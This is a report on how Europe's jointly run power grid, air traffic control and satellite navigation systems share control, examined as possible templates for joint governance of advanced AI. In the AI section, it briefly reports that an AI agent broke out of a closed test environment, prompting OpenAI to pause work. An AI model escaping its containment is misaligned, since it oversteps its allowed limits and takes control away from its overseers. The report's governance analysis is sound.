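# Jointly Operated Cross-Border Infrastructure as a Template for Shared Control of Advanced AI

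## Three shared infrastructures and the question they raise for AI

Under joint control of infrastructure, no state can decide alone how to run a shared system. European grid operators have worked together across borders since the 1950s. Nearly all states follow common air traffic rules under a 1944 convention, and the European Union's member states own the Galileo satellite navigation system through the Union. In the past few years, researchers, politicians and AI companies have suggested some kind of joint control for advanced AI, meaning today's most capable systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next. Whether these infrastructures can serve as a template depends on how they work in detail and how closely AI resembles them.

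### Power, air traffic and navigation

A power grid carries electricity from power stations to consumers. The wires do not store electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. In a synchronous grid, the large rotating generators turn in step and produce alternating current at one frequency, which in Europe is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz). When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops across the whole set of connected grids, called a synchronous area. If a large power station fails in Spain, instruments in Poland register it within seconds. Nobody owns the whole system; a transmission system operator runs the high-voltage grid of a country or part of one and usually owns the lines there, while other companies own the power stations. Countries connect their grids so that they can cover each other's failures and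 trade power. Once connected, they cannot manage their own lines in isolation, because current spreads over every available path, including paths through a third country. *Interconnected Europe*, a guide from the association of European transmission system operators (ENTSO-E), treats coordination with neighbours as part of managing one's own grid.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. They follow each flight on radar, radio the pilot a height and a heading, and hand the flight over to the next controller when it leaves their block of airspace. The largest blocks are flight information regions, each with one named authority that provides air traffic services. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory and must ensure, as far as practicable, that somebody provides these services there, though it need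 not do so itself. Governments historically did the work through their own departments, as *Lines in the Sky* (2024) by CANSO, the service providers' trade association, recounts, but by 2012 there were around 60 autonomous providers in the world, most of them monopolies inside one country's borders. The radars and control centres mostly belong to these national bodies. National borders make poor working boundaries because, where a border winds, an aircraft may change controllers several times in a short stretch, and each handover adds work for pilots and controllers. The convention's technical annex on air traffic services therefore recommends drawing airspace around routes and efficient service, and it allows a state to delegate air traffic control to another state without losing sovereignty. Such arrangements remain the exception, though CANSO would like to see more of them.

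A satellite navigation system lets a receiver work out its position and the exact time. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, which gives a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so the measured distance to satellite *i* is

measured distance = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *c* · *b*

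where **x** is the receiver's position, **s**ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. That makes four unknowns (three coordinates and *b*), and so the receiver needs four satellites. An error of one millionth of a second in a satellite's clock shifts the measured distance by 300 metres. Ground stations must keep correcting the clocks and orbits, and whoever runs the ground stations controls the service. The United States owns the Global Positioning System (GPS), and its Space Force operates it; the European Union owns Galileo. Both cross borders by geometry. Their satellites circle more than 20,000 kilometres up, and a constellation that covers one continent around the clock at that height covers almost all the others too.

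### Four meanings of joint control

People who call for joint control of AI may mean joint ownership, joint rule-making or joint operation. Under joint ownership, states pay for the assets together and hold shares in them, as they did in Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation founded in 1964 that some AI proposals take as their model. Joint rule-making requires less, since each party keeps and runs its own assets under rules that all of them helped to write. Under joint operation, a common staff or control room gives the daily orders.

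The effect of sharing the power to stop the system depends on whether one party can use that power alone. If any party can halt the system, each has a veto over running it, but if all of them must act together to halt it, each has a veto over stopping it.

An arrangement can have one of these features without the rest, as the three infrastructures show.

| System | Who owns it | Who makes the rules | Who runs it day to day | Who can stop it |
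|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental European grid | Mostly national operators, each its own part | Jointly, through EU law and agreements among operators | Each operator in its own area, with shared advice | Each operator can disconnect its own lines; no joint switch |
| Air traffic control | Mostly national bodies | Jointly, through the UN's civil aviation organisation, ICAO | Mostly national bodies; common providers in some regions | Each state, for its own airspace |
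| Galileo | The European Union | EU institutions, with the member states | An EU agency | Member states' governments together, in the EU Council |
| GPS | The United States | The United States | The US Space Force | The United States |

The grid has strong common rules and almost no common ownership. Its operation is partly national and partly joint. Regional coordination centres, European bodies that study the grid across borders, run calculations from a year ahead until an hour before delivery and recommend actions to the national operators. ENTSO-E reports that operators follow the advice in the clear majority of cases, though it gives no figure. Operators may depart from the advice to prevent outages.

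In some places, states operate air traffic control jointly. A single centre at Maastricht handles the upper airspace of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, and CANSO also describes common providers in Africa and Central America. Each state still keeps its sovereignty under these arrangements. A state that delegates its airspace continues to set the requirements for the service, and safety oversight does not pass automatically to the provider's home state.

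Galileo comes closest to joint control in all four senses, but its owners already had a common budget, legislature and court before they launched the first satellite. By contrast, billions of people outside the United States rely on GPS, but their governments have no vote on how it runs. Even wide dependence on a system therefore does not give its users a share in control.

For the grid and air traffic in the table, the power to stop stays national, and the common rules exist mainly to keep a service going. Many proposals for AI would do the reverse by creating a common power to slow or halt development. The grid and air traffic, the two oldest arrangements, are therefore the least useful models for that power.

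### What there is to control in advanced AI

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and train the model by having computers process an enormous amount of text and other data. The computers adjust the weights step by step so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. The first and usually largest stage is called pre-training, and later stages shape the model's behaviour and skills. One complete training process is called a training run. Control over training means deciding whether a run may start, how large it may be and what safety work must come first.

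Developers train and run AI on compute, which consists of chips and data centres. Compute looks more like traditional infrastructure than any other part of advanced AI, because data centres are large, use a great deal of power, and stand on some state's territory.

The weights, however, can be copied, and anyone with a copy has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft and cannot undo one. A state that leaves a shared AI project can take the whole product with it by copying the weights, whereas a state that leaves a shared grid cannot take the grid.

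Finally, deployment means putting a trained model to use. The users may be the public or only the developer's own staff. Internal use counts because developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a model can speed up AI development before anyone outside the company sees it.

At present AI companies decide for themselves how to handle training, weights and deployment, as Anthropic did for all three in one announcement. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) gives Amodei's main reasons as better security for the weights and better alignment, that is, making the model act as its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

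### Where things stand in late 2026

No frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, is under joint state control today. Individual companies build these models, hold the weights and decide when to release them, within any legal limits their home states set.

The nearest thing to an exception is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory that does not yet have a model. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first stage will have more than €1 billion, of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The laboratory's legal form still needs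 approval, and work is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If the laboratory succeeds, it will be an example of pooled resources and perhaps of joint operation, but it would give its founders no say over anyone else's models. The founders also promise open science, and if that includes publishing the weights, they will soon lose control of their own models too.

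The more active debate is about rules and limits on AI development. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues that people must keep control of their future, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. It proposes that the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before passing a given capability threshold.

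They argue for common limits on competitive grounds, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

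A limit needs a scale, and OpenAI backs one called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in a test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word, given the words before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes that developers compare their scores and build shared safety standards on them, and publishes some of OpenAI's own scores as a start.

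Pachocki concedes that scores on this measure are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI also measured its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders do not have. Grid operators in Portugal and Poland, by contrast, can each measure the grid's frequency and get the same number, so neither has to trust the other.

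The second principle is hard to apply for a different reason. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its model does. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, somebody will have to decide whether imperfect evidence is good enough, and who decides may matter more than how the rule is worded.

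Of the four meanings, OpenAI is asking for joint rule-making, with a way to slow or stop development, and it is addressing companies. Faisal notes that Altman and Brockman do not mention governments, whereas Amodei published proposals for legislation the same day. Elsewhere OpenAI has promised to work for compatible international approaches to when development should slow or stop, so it does not seem to consider this a matter for industry alone. Governments do not consider it one either. The United States and China have opened talks on AI, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027.

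Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The people who run shared grids, airspace and satellites have had to settle such questions because their systems would not work otherwise. For each system, the first question is who gives the orders, especially when members disagree and have only minutes to act. The second is how disputes end, and whether a court, an arbitrator or a vote can bind a member that loses. The third is what follows a breach, including who notices it, who pays, and what the other members can do about defection, which means breaking the rules for one's own gain without leaving.

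## How national grid operators share control of one power system

When a large power station fails on the continental European grid, there is no time to discuss who should make up the loss, so the operators agreed on a formula in advance. Each operator computes it for its own area every few seconds. No higher control room gives orders to the national ones. Joint decisions are made earlier, in the common rules and in the planning for the following day. Since a near-collapse in 2006, governments and operators have argued about how far a common body may give orders at that earlier stage.

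### One frequency and several layers of reserve

Frequency is the same throughout a synchronous area because the generators keep one another in step. A generator that starts to lag feeds less power into the network, so its turbine has less to push against and speeds it up again, while one that runs ahead feeds in more and slows down. Within seconds they all settle at the same speed. No operator can therefore hold 50 hertz for its own country alone, and because a shortage affects all of them, each is somewhat tempted to let the others correct it.

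The response to a shortage comes in stages. The first is automatic and happens in all countries at once. Certain power stations, batteries and large consumers hold some capacity in reserve, measure the frequency themselves, and raise their output or cut their consumption in proportion to its fall. These frequency containment reserves halt the fall within about half a minute, without a signal from any control room. They cannot fully restore the frequency, because they respond only while it deviates from 50 hertz.

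The operator of the area where the shortage arose is responsible for the second layer. It calls up frequency restoration reserves, first through an automatic controller that updates its instructions to power stations at least every five seconds, then by manual order. In continental Europe, these reserves should return the frequency to 50 hertz within 15 minutes, freeing the first layer for the next failure. Some operators keep a third, slower layer to relieve the second.

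### The formula that assigns the duty to act

For the second layer to work, each operator has to know whether the shortage is its own. The frequency cannot show this, since it is the same for everyone. The flows across the border are not enough either: after a failure, the area in trouble imports more than planned and its helpers export more than planned, so all of them are off schedule. The area control error (ACE) combines the two measurements. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the main EU rulebook for running the grid, defines it as

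ACE = ΔP + *K* · Δ*f*

Δ*P* is the area's actual exchange with other areas minus its planned exchange, in megawatts (MW). Exports count as positive, following ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019). Δ*f* is the actual frequency minus 50 hertz. *K*, in MW per hertz, measures how strongly the area responds by itself when the frequency changes. It covers the automatic reserves and the natural change in consumers' demand, since many motors draw less power when they turn more slowly.

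Take a system with a total *K* of 20,000 MW/Hz, in which every area is on schedule. Area A, with a *K* of 1,000 MW/Hz, loses a 300 MW power station. The frequency falls until the automatic responses of all areas add up to 300 MW:

Δ*f* = −300 / 20,000 = −0.015 Hz

Area A itself responds with 1,000 × 0.015 = 15 MW, and the other 285 MW flow in from abroad. Its neighbour B, with a *K* of 2,000 MW/Hz, exports 30 MW more than planned.

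| Area | *K* (MW/Hz) | ΔP (MW) | *K* · Δ*f* (MW) | ACE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which lost the power station | 1,000 | −285 | −15 | −300 |
| B, a neighbour | 2,000 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| All other areas together | 17,000 | +255 | −255 | 0 |

A's error equals the lost power station's output, so A's operator has to replace 300 MW. B is also off schedule, but only by the extra power it is required to export to help, so its operator doesn't need to do anything. Once A's reserves come in, the frequency rises and B's extra exports fall automatically.

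This holds for a loss of any size. If an area loses *L* megawatts, its exchange shifts by ΔP = −*L* − *K* · Δ*f*, and adding *K* · Δ*f* leaves an ACE of −*L*, whatever happens elsewhere. The method's weakness is that operators can only estimate *K*. If B's operator sets *K* at 1,800 when the true response is 2,000, B's ACE is 30 − 27 = +3 MW, and its controller starts to withdraw help while the frequency is still low. If the estimate is 2,200, the ACE is −3 MW, and B gives slightly more help than required. The European Commission's definition therefore sets *K* as close as practical to the true response, or above it.

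The operators also have to agree on the measurements. Under ENTSO-E's policy, two operators that share a cross-border line must choose one meter for it, so that neither can report an import that the other does not record as an export. An operator that must correct an error can use reserves in other countries through common platforms. If one area is 100 MW short while another has 100 MW too much, the two can cancel their errors instead of activating reserves in opposite directions. The platform records such a transfer as a flow over an imaginary line, and the formula then assigns each area only the error that remains.

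Two coordination centres watch the frequency for the whole area and alert all operators when it strays too far from its target. A formula can assign an operator the duty to correct a shortfall, but it can't ensure that the operator does so. In early 2018, nobody corrected a shortfall in Kosovo, and the frequency of the whole area stayed slightly low for weeks.

### A contract among companies, with EU law behind it

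The duty rests on a contract, the Synchronous Area Framework Agreement. It took effect on 14 April 2019 and replaced a 2005 agreement, according to ENTSO-E's *First milestone of future synchronous connection of the Baltic power system* (2019). The parties are grid companies, not states. ENTSO-E's *List of Parties* has 33, including four from Germany. Twenty-six are from EU countries, including the three Baltic operators, which have since left the Russian-run grid. The other seven are from Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and Ukraine.

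For the EU operators, the contract supplies details within a framework set by law. Article 118 of the 2017 regulation requires all operators of a synchronous area to jointly propose terms on matters such as the size of the automatic reserves, the division of responsibilities, and the procedure when reserves run out. They must then conclude an operating agreement. National regulators must approve some of its contents, including the rules for sizing the automatic reserves, but the operators settle much of the rest among themselves. They revise the agreement often, and by July 2024 the amendment numbers had reached 36. A separate annex covers accounting and settlement, including payment for unscheduled energy flows.

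The contract extends EU rules to the seven operators outside the EU, which EU regulations do not bind. Swissgrid's *SAFA* explains that the Swiss operator and the others have committed themselves to the EU's technical rules, known as network codes, and to the rules that the operators developed jointly. Swissgrid has a say in the agreement, because amendments need the parties' approval, but Switzerland has no vote on the underlying EU legislation. The operators made some allowance for differences. Five Balkan companies had temporary exemptions from parts of the policy on reserves until April 2022, and those in Serbia and North Macedonia had some of theirs renewed.

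### The system split of November 2006

The grid split apart on the evening of 4 November 2006, even though the rules for balancing worked. E.ON Netz, then the operator in much of northern Germany, had agreed to switch off a high-voltage line across the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass underneath. The neighbouring operators had checked the plan for a shutdown at one o'clock the next morning. The shipyard then asked to move the passage three hours earlier. E.ON Netz agreed but told its neighbours only that evening, too late to reduce the power trades already scheduled for those hours.

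E.ON Netz switched the line off at 21:38, and its current moved to other lines. One of them, between E.ON Netz's area and its neighbour RWE's, came close to its limit. The companies had set different limits for the equipment at their ends of the line, and the staff at E.ON Netz did not know that RWE's was lower. At 22:10 they changed the connections in a substation to relieve the line, without first simulating the effect or consulting RWE. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 and the line disconnected automatically.

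Other lines then overloaded one after another, and in less than half a minute continental Europe's grid split into three parts. The western part was short of almost 9,000 MW. Its frequency dropped to about 49 hertz, and automatic devices cut off more than 15 million households to stop the fall. The north-eastern part had too much power, and its frequency rose above 51 hertz. Operators reconnected the three parts in under 40 minutes.

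In its final report, UCTE, the operators' association at the time, said the two main causes were that E.ON Netz had broken the N−1 rule, under which the grid must be able to lose any one important element without overloading the rest, and that the operators had coordinated too little. Operators could not have seen the danger from the area control error, which shows whether an area is in balance, because the areas were close enough to balance until the split. The danger came from the load on particular lines, which depended on what several companies were doing at once, and no one had a full view of it.

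In 2008 operators in western and central Europe founded the first regional centres, Coreso in Brussels and a joint security initiative in Munich that later became TSCNET. Each centre merges the national grid models into one and calculates how the failure of a given line or power station would affect the region. Operators joined voluntarily at first, then made participation mandatory for themselves in an agreement of December 2015 (ENTSO-E, 2015). The 2017 regulation turned that requirement into law. The centres still could not give orders, and each operator was to decide for itself whether to follow their recommendations.

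### The dispute over binding powers

In November 2016 the European Commission proposed replacing these bodies with "regional operational centres", whose decisions would bind the national operators in four fields: calculating how much power may cross each border, analysing grid security, setting the size of reserves, and buying reserves jointly. The operators could have refused a decision only where the safety of the system was at stake.

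The Commission based its case on how electricity flows and on operators' incentives. Current flows across borders regardless of who runs each grid, and wind and solar power were making these flows larger and harder to predict. An operator that decides alone also tends to protect its own grid at its neighbours' expense. If a line inside its country is overloaded, the cheapest remedy is often to let in less foreign power, which imposes costs on traders and consumers on both sides of the border. The law that eventually passed, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019), retains this complaint in its preamble, which calls uncoordinated cuts in cross-border capacity "a serious obstacle" to a working internal market.

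The operators objected mainly that the plan would separate authority from responsibility. The Polish operator has to answer under Polish law for a blackout in Poland, and under the plan it would have had to answer for decisions made by a centre elsewhere. The operators also feared confusion in an emergency, because two bodies would be entitled to decide and there would be little time to work out which should. In April 2016, before the Commission published its plan, ENTSO-E had called for regional forums where ministries, regulators and technical experts would meet. These would have brought governments closer together while leaving operating decisions with the national operators.

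Governments had a related worry, because the EU treaties let each member state choose its energy sources and the general structure of its supply, and a government gets blamed for a blackout no matter who caused it. Several national parliaments formally objected that the Commission was taking over matters that belonged to the states.

The argument from responsibility is strong for decisions made in seconds but weaker for the plan's main calculations, which planners make hours or days ahead, when there is time to check an instruction and object to it. Bad planning also contributed more than slow reactions to the 2006 split. That case does not prove that binding powers were necessary, however. E.ON Netz broke an existing rule, and a centre with a full model of the region but no power to give orders might have caught the error if E.ON Netz had told it about the new time.

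### What a regional centre may order

The 2019 compromise kept the centres but renamed them regional coordination centres. Article 37 of the European Union's regulation lists sixteen tasks for them. For two of these, calculating cross-border capacity and analysing grid security, a centre issues "coordinated actions". For the other fourteen, which include planning when lines go out of service and forecasting shortages, it issues weaker recommendations. The Commission had wanted binding decisions on the sizing and purchase of reserves, but the centres issue only recommendations on these as well.

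Under Article 42 an operator must carry out a coordinated action unless doing so would violate its operational security limits, such as the maximum current on a line. Suppose a centre finds that the failure of a line in one country would overload a line in the next, and instructs the first country's operator to have a power station reduce its output by 200 MW. The operator may refuse if the reduction would overload one of its own lines, but not because it would be expensive. If it refuses, it must report its detailed reasons to the centre and the region's other operators without undue delay. The centre then assesses how the refusal affects the other operators and may propose a different set of actions. An operator can also ask for a review, but must comply in the meantime unless its security limits are at risk.

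The operator has more freedom with a recommendation. If the centre advises it to hold larger reserves, the operator can decline because of the cost, as long as it sends a justification to the centre and the other operators.

Even a coordinated action therefore falls short of an order. Each operator defines its own security limits, within the EU's rules, and so has some influence over when it may refuse. Article 42 gives the centre no means of overruling a refusal. The preamble calls for careful monitoring of refusals, so that operators do not use security as a pretext for keeping foreign power out. The centres must also report every year on how far operators have carried out the centres' coordinated actions and recommendations, and publish the results except for confidential details. An operator that refuses too often will have to explain itself to its regulator and its neighbours, but it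 keeps control of its lines.

The centres' governance reflects the same balance. All the operators in a region sit on the management board, but the board has no say in daily work, which the centre must carry out independently of national interests and the operators' own. The operators remain responsible for keeping the grid secure. A region's member states can jointly extend coordinated actions to further tasks, so the Commission's original aim remains possible wherever governments agree. The existing powers have taken time to come into use. In mid-2025, six years after the regulation, a timetable from ENTSO-E (2025) still listed the joint security analysis as due to be introduced in stages.

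### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Operators took 12 hours to fully restore the grid in Portugal and 16 in Spain (The Portugal News, 2026). The 2017 regulation requires a joint technical investigation of a blackout this large, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes how this one worked. Forty-nine experts from operators, regulators and regional centres took part, led by one expert each from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected. They published their final report on 20 March 2026 and left questions of liability to the national authorities.

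The failure began with voltage, the electrical pressure in the lines. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, and each operator has to manage it locally. It rises when too little equipment absorbs reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and large coils and suitably adjusted power stations absorb it.

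ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the sequence. At 12:32:57, generators in southern and western Spain began to disconnect because of high voltage or faults in local equipment. Within 20 seconds, three groups of disconnections had removed about 2,000 MW of generation. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more of them to disconnect. Many of the remaining solar and wind plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Staff had to switch the coils that lower voltage by hand, which took too long. At 12:33:19 the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.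 Automatic devices cut off consumers, as they had in 2006, but this corrects low frequency and could not stop a collapse that high voltage had started.

One finding on cross-border coordination is that a joint procedure solved one problem but reduced the safety margin against another. Earlier that day, power had been swinging back and forth across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators used a common protocol to calm the swings. This also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage in Spain, though it was still within the permitted range at that point. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator and so an interested party, points out that it and its French counterpart continually update the procedure. The final report goes further and calls for a framework to damp such swings across the whole synchronous area, according to the trade publication Enlit.

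The panel also found that Spain and Portugal had different upper limits for 400-kilovolt lines, 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal. The Spanish limit left little room below the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Portugal's stricter limit did not prevent the blackout there, because its only connection to the rest of the European grid runs through Spain. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) notes that the panel's report suggests harmonising the permitted ranges.

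Better coordination alone would probably not have prevented the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes a passage from the final report that identifies the failure of voltage control inside the Spanish system as the key phenomenon. A regional centre could not have intervened once the cascade had begun, because its calculations end about an hour before delivery and the cascade took less than half a minute. The centres ran their own investigation afterwards, and the panel included their conclusions in the final report, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain*. The automatic separation at the French border protected the rest of the European grid, which operated normally apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of south-western France.

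## How states hand airspace to a common air traffic controller

Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands let controllers at a common centre in Maastricht give orders directly to pilots above their territory. Each government keeps its own aviation law and a veto over the centre's budget. Europe's grid operators, by contrast, take advice from common centres but give the operating orders themselves.

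### What a state transfers when it delegates

If state A asks state B to control part of its airspace, B's controllers tell pilots there when to climb, turn or slow down. Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention limits B's responsibility to technical and operational matters. A remains sovereign, so it still makes the law there and must ensure that somebody supervises B's work.

Governments can delegate air traffic control by treaty, but CANSO reports that it is more common for one national provider to hand a piece of airspace to its neighbour through a letter of agreement between the two companies or agencies. Some of these letters are not backed by any agreement between the states. They deal with procedures and equipment, and may leave out payment on the understanding that the services each provider gives the other will balance out. In the 1990s Eurocontrol, the European organisation for the safety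 of air navigation, drafted a model agreement for states that also covered liability, licensing, military aircraft and accident investigation. It has largely fallen out of use as a separate document, though a Eurocontrol template for letters between control centres still uses its headings.

A state that relies on others for air traffic services depends on good relations with them, as Qatar found in 2017 when its neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft.

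### How the Maastricht centre came about

In December 1960, Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the convention that created Eurocontrol. They intended it to control all of their upper airspace, where aircraft cruise, and planners imagined four to six control centres for the whole of Europe. France and Britain then declined to hand over theirs, mainly because their armed forces used the same airspace.

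The other four members went ahead. In 1964 Eurocontrol's members agreed to build a centre on Dutch territory, and in 1972 it began to control the upper airspace of Belgium and Luxembourg. It took on north-western Germany in 1974 and the Netherlands in 1986. Eurocontrol built two more centres, at Karlsruhe and Shannon, but these passed to Germany and Ireland. By 1981 the members had given Eurocontrol a more modest purpose. In the preamble to that year's amending protocol, they stressed common planning and the management of traffic flows (FCDO, 1987).

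Maastricht now covers 262,000 square kilometres of airspace above about 7,500 metres, according to EUROCONTROL's *Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre*. *Aviation leaders meet in Maastricht to mark 50 years of cross-border cooperation* (BlueSky News, 2022) reports that the centre handled more than 1.9 million flights a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, making it the third-busiest in Europe.

### Who decides what at Maastricht

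The centre operates under a treaty that the four states and Eurocontrol signed on 25 November 1986. It took effect on 19 February 1990, after Germany and Luxembourg ratified it in late 1989, according to Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Provision and Operation of Air Traffic Services*. The text is in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de terbeschikkingstelling en exploitatie van installaties en diensten* (1987), part of the Dutch treaty series. Article 1 makes Eurocontrol responsible for running the service, while each state keeps its powers over aviation law, regulation, the organisation of its airspace, and relations with airlines and international bodies. The states also agreed to let the centre use certain national radars and radio stations free of charge, so it has depended on their equipment from the start.

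Under the 1986 voting rule, a measure that Eurocontrol's members could pass by majority needed two-thirds of the votes cast, including those of all four Maastricht states. Any one of the four could therefore block a decision about the centre, as could other members who together cast more than a third of the votes against it.

The rule changed because of a dispute over money. The four states paid for the centre's investments and operation, while all of Eurocontrol's members shared the cost of the support it received from the rest of the organisation. According to Luxembourg's government, the members agreed in 2015, after years of discussion, that the four would take over nearly all of these shared costs and gain more control in return (Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord, fait à Bruxelles* (2021)). The four states' share of one item, certain benefits and tax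 compensation for retired staff, rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 100 per cent from 2022. This item was forecast to cost them about €20 million in 2025. The German government told parliament that it would recover its extra costs through the charges airlines pay (Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu der Vereinbarung vom 17. Dezember 2020* (2021)).

The amended treaty entered into force on 1 July 2022, six months after the target date, according to Treaty Database's *Agreement amending the Agreement relating to the Provision and Operation*. It created the Maastricht Decision-Making Body, in which only the four states sit. Its decisions must be unanimous and bind all four. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de terbeschikkingstelling en exploitatie van installaties en diensten* (2021) prints the new division of powers:

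| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Orders to pilots | The centre's controllers |
| Daily operation, staff and equipment | The centre's director |
| Budget, investment, layout of control sectors, emergency plans, appointment of the director | The four states, unanimously |
| Other measures that need a majority in Eurocontrol | Two-thirds of the votes cast by Eurocontrol's members, including all four states |
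| Aviation law and regulation | Each state, for its own airspace |

The four states did not get everything they had agreed with the other members. Giving them final approval of staff employment terms, for example, would have required amending the Eurocontrol convention, which governments had decided not to do. Instead, when the four agree on a proposal of this kind, the other members are considered to have accepted it unless they object.

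The need for unanimity is a limited obstacle because the four states vote on plans and budgets, not on how controllers handle individual flights. A government can delay a new sector layout for years, but controllers keep using the old one in the meantime.

The states also supervise the centre jointly. The Dutch authority leads safety oversight in coordination with the other three, and the Belgian authority issues the controllers' licences. A controller with a Belgian licence can therefore direct an aircraft over Hanover. CANSO notes that European rules were not written for such a centre and that keeping the oversight from fragmenting takes a lot of coordination and pragmatism.

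### Costs, liability and leaving

The centre does not charge airlines. The four states pay for it and include their shares in the route charges for their own airspace. Under the 1986 arrangement they divided the cost according to the number of controllers assigned to each state's airspace. In October 2023 they approved a finer formula, for use from January 2025, which Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de terbeschikkingstelling en exploitatie van installaties en diensten* (2024) sets out in words. In symbols, the share of state *i* is

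shareᵢ = Σₛ (*a*ᵢₛ · *h*ₛ) / Σₛ *h*ₛ

where *a*ᵢₛ is the fraction of sector *s* that lies above state *i*, and *h*ₛ is the time controllers spent at their desks working that sector during the year. Belgium and Luxembourg count as one and split their share 97 to 3.

Suppose there are only two sectors. The first takes 10,000 controller hours and lies 70 per cent above Germany and 30 per cent above the Netherlands. The second takes 5,000 hours and lies 20 per cent above the Netherlands and 80 per cent above Belgium and Luxembourg. Germany's share is 7,000 hours, the Dutch share is 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000, and the combined share of Belgium and Luxembourg is 4,000. Germany therefore pays 47 per cent of the cost, the Netherlands pays 27 per cent, and Belgium and Luxembourg together pay 27 per cent, of which Luxembourg pays less than one percentage point.

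The states fix their shares of the cost in advance from earlier data, compare them each year with the hours actually worked, and spread the difference over later contributions. Each state pays for the work its airspace causes, and the figures come from the centre's own records, so no government has to rely on another's report. If the four states cannot agree on an exceptional revision, the existing shares still apply.

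The treaty also settles in advance who pays for an accident. If a service that a state supplies to the centre, such as radar data, causes damage, the state is liable to the extent that it was at fault. Otherwise Eurocontrol protects the four states against claims that arise from the centre's work. Eurocontrol belongs to all its members, which numbered 41 when CANSO wrote, so a claim could in theory reach countries that Maastricht has never served. The four have therefore promised to cover the other 37, and Eurocontrol carries insurance.

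Any of the four states, or Eurocontrol, may give the Belgian government notice to end the agreement. The notice takes effect after six years, and whoever gave it bears the resulting costs. Article 15 has no procedure for one state to leave while the other three continue, so one government's notice would put the future of the entire centre in doubt. The others would have six years to negotiate a successor or rebuild national services. The 2022 amendment left this article unchanged, and nobody has had to use it so far. The founders also hoped that more states would join, but none have.

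### Military traffic

Fighter aircraft do not keep to airline routes, and governments are reluctant to let foreigners direct them. The Maastricht centre took on military flights gradually. From 1975 a German military unit worked in the same building and controlled military flights over north-western Germany. In 2017 the centre took over the unit's staff and work, and also began controlling military flights in Dutch upper airspace.

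The Netherlands made a separate agreement with Eurocontrol for the Maastricht centre to control its military flights. The aim, according to the preamble published on Overheid.nl, is better service for both civil and military users. More than 95 per cent of the centre's operational staff have since trained to handle both kinds of traffic. Belgium chose a looser arrangement. Its defence ministry uses the centre's technical system, but Maastricht does not control its military flights. National authorities still oversee the military service, with the Dutch military aviation authority responsible for Dutch airspace and the German supervisory authority for German airspace.

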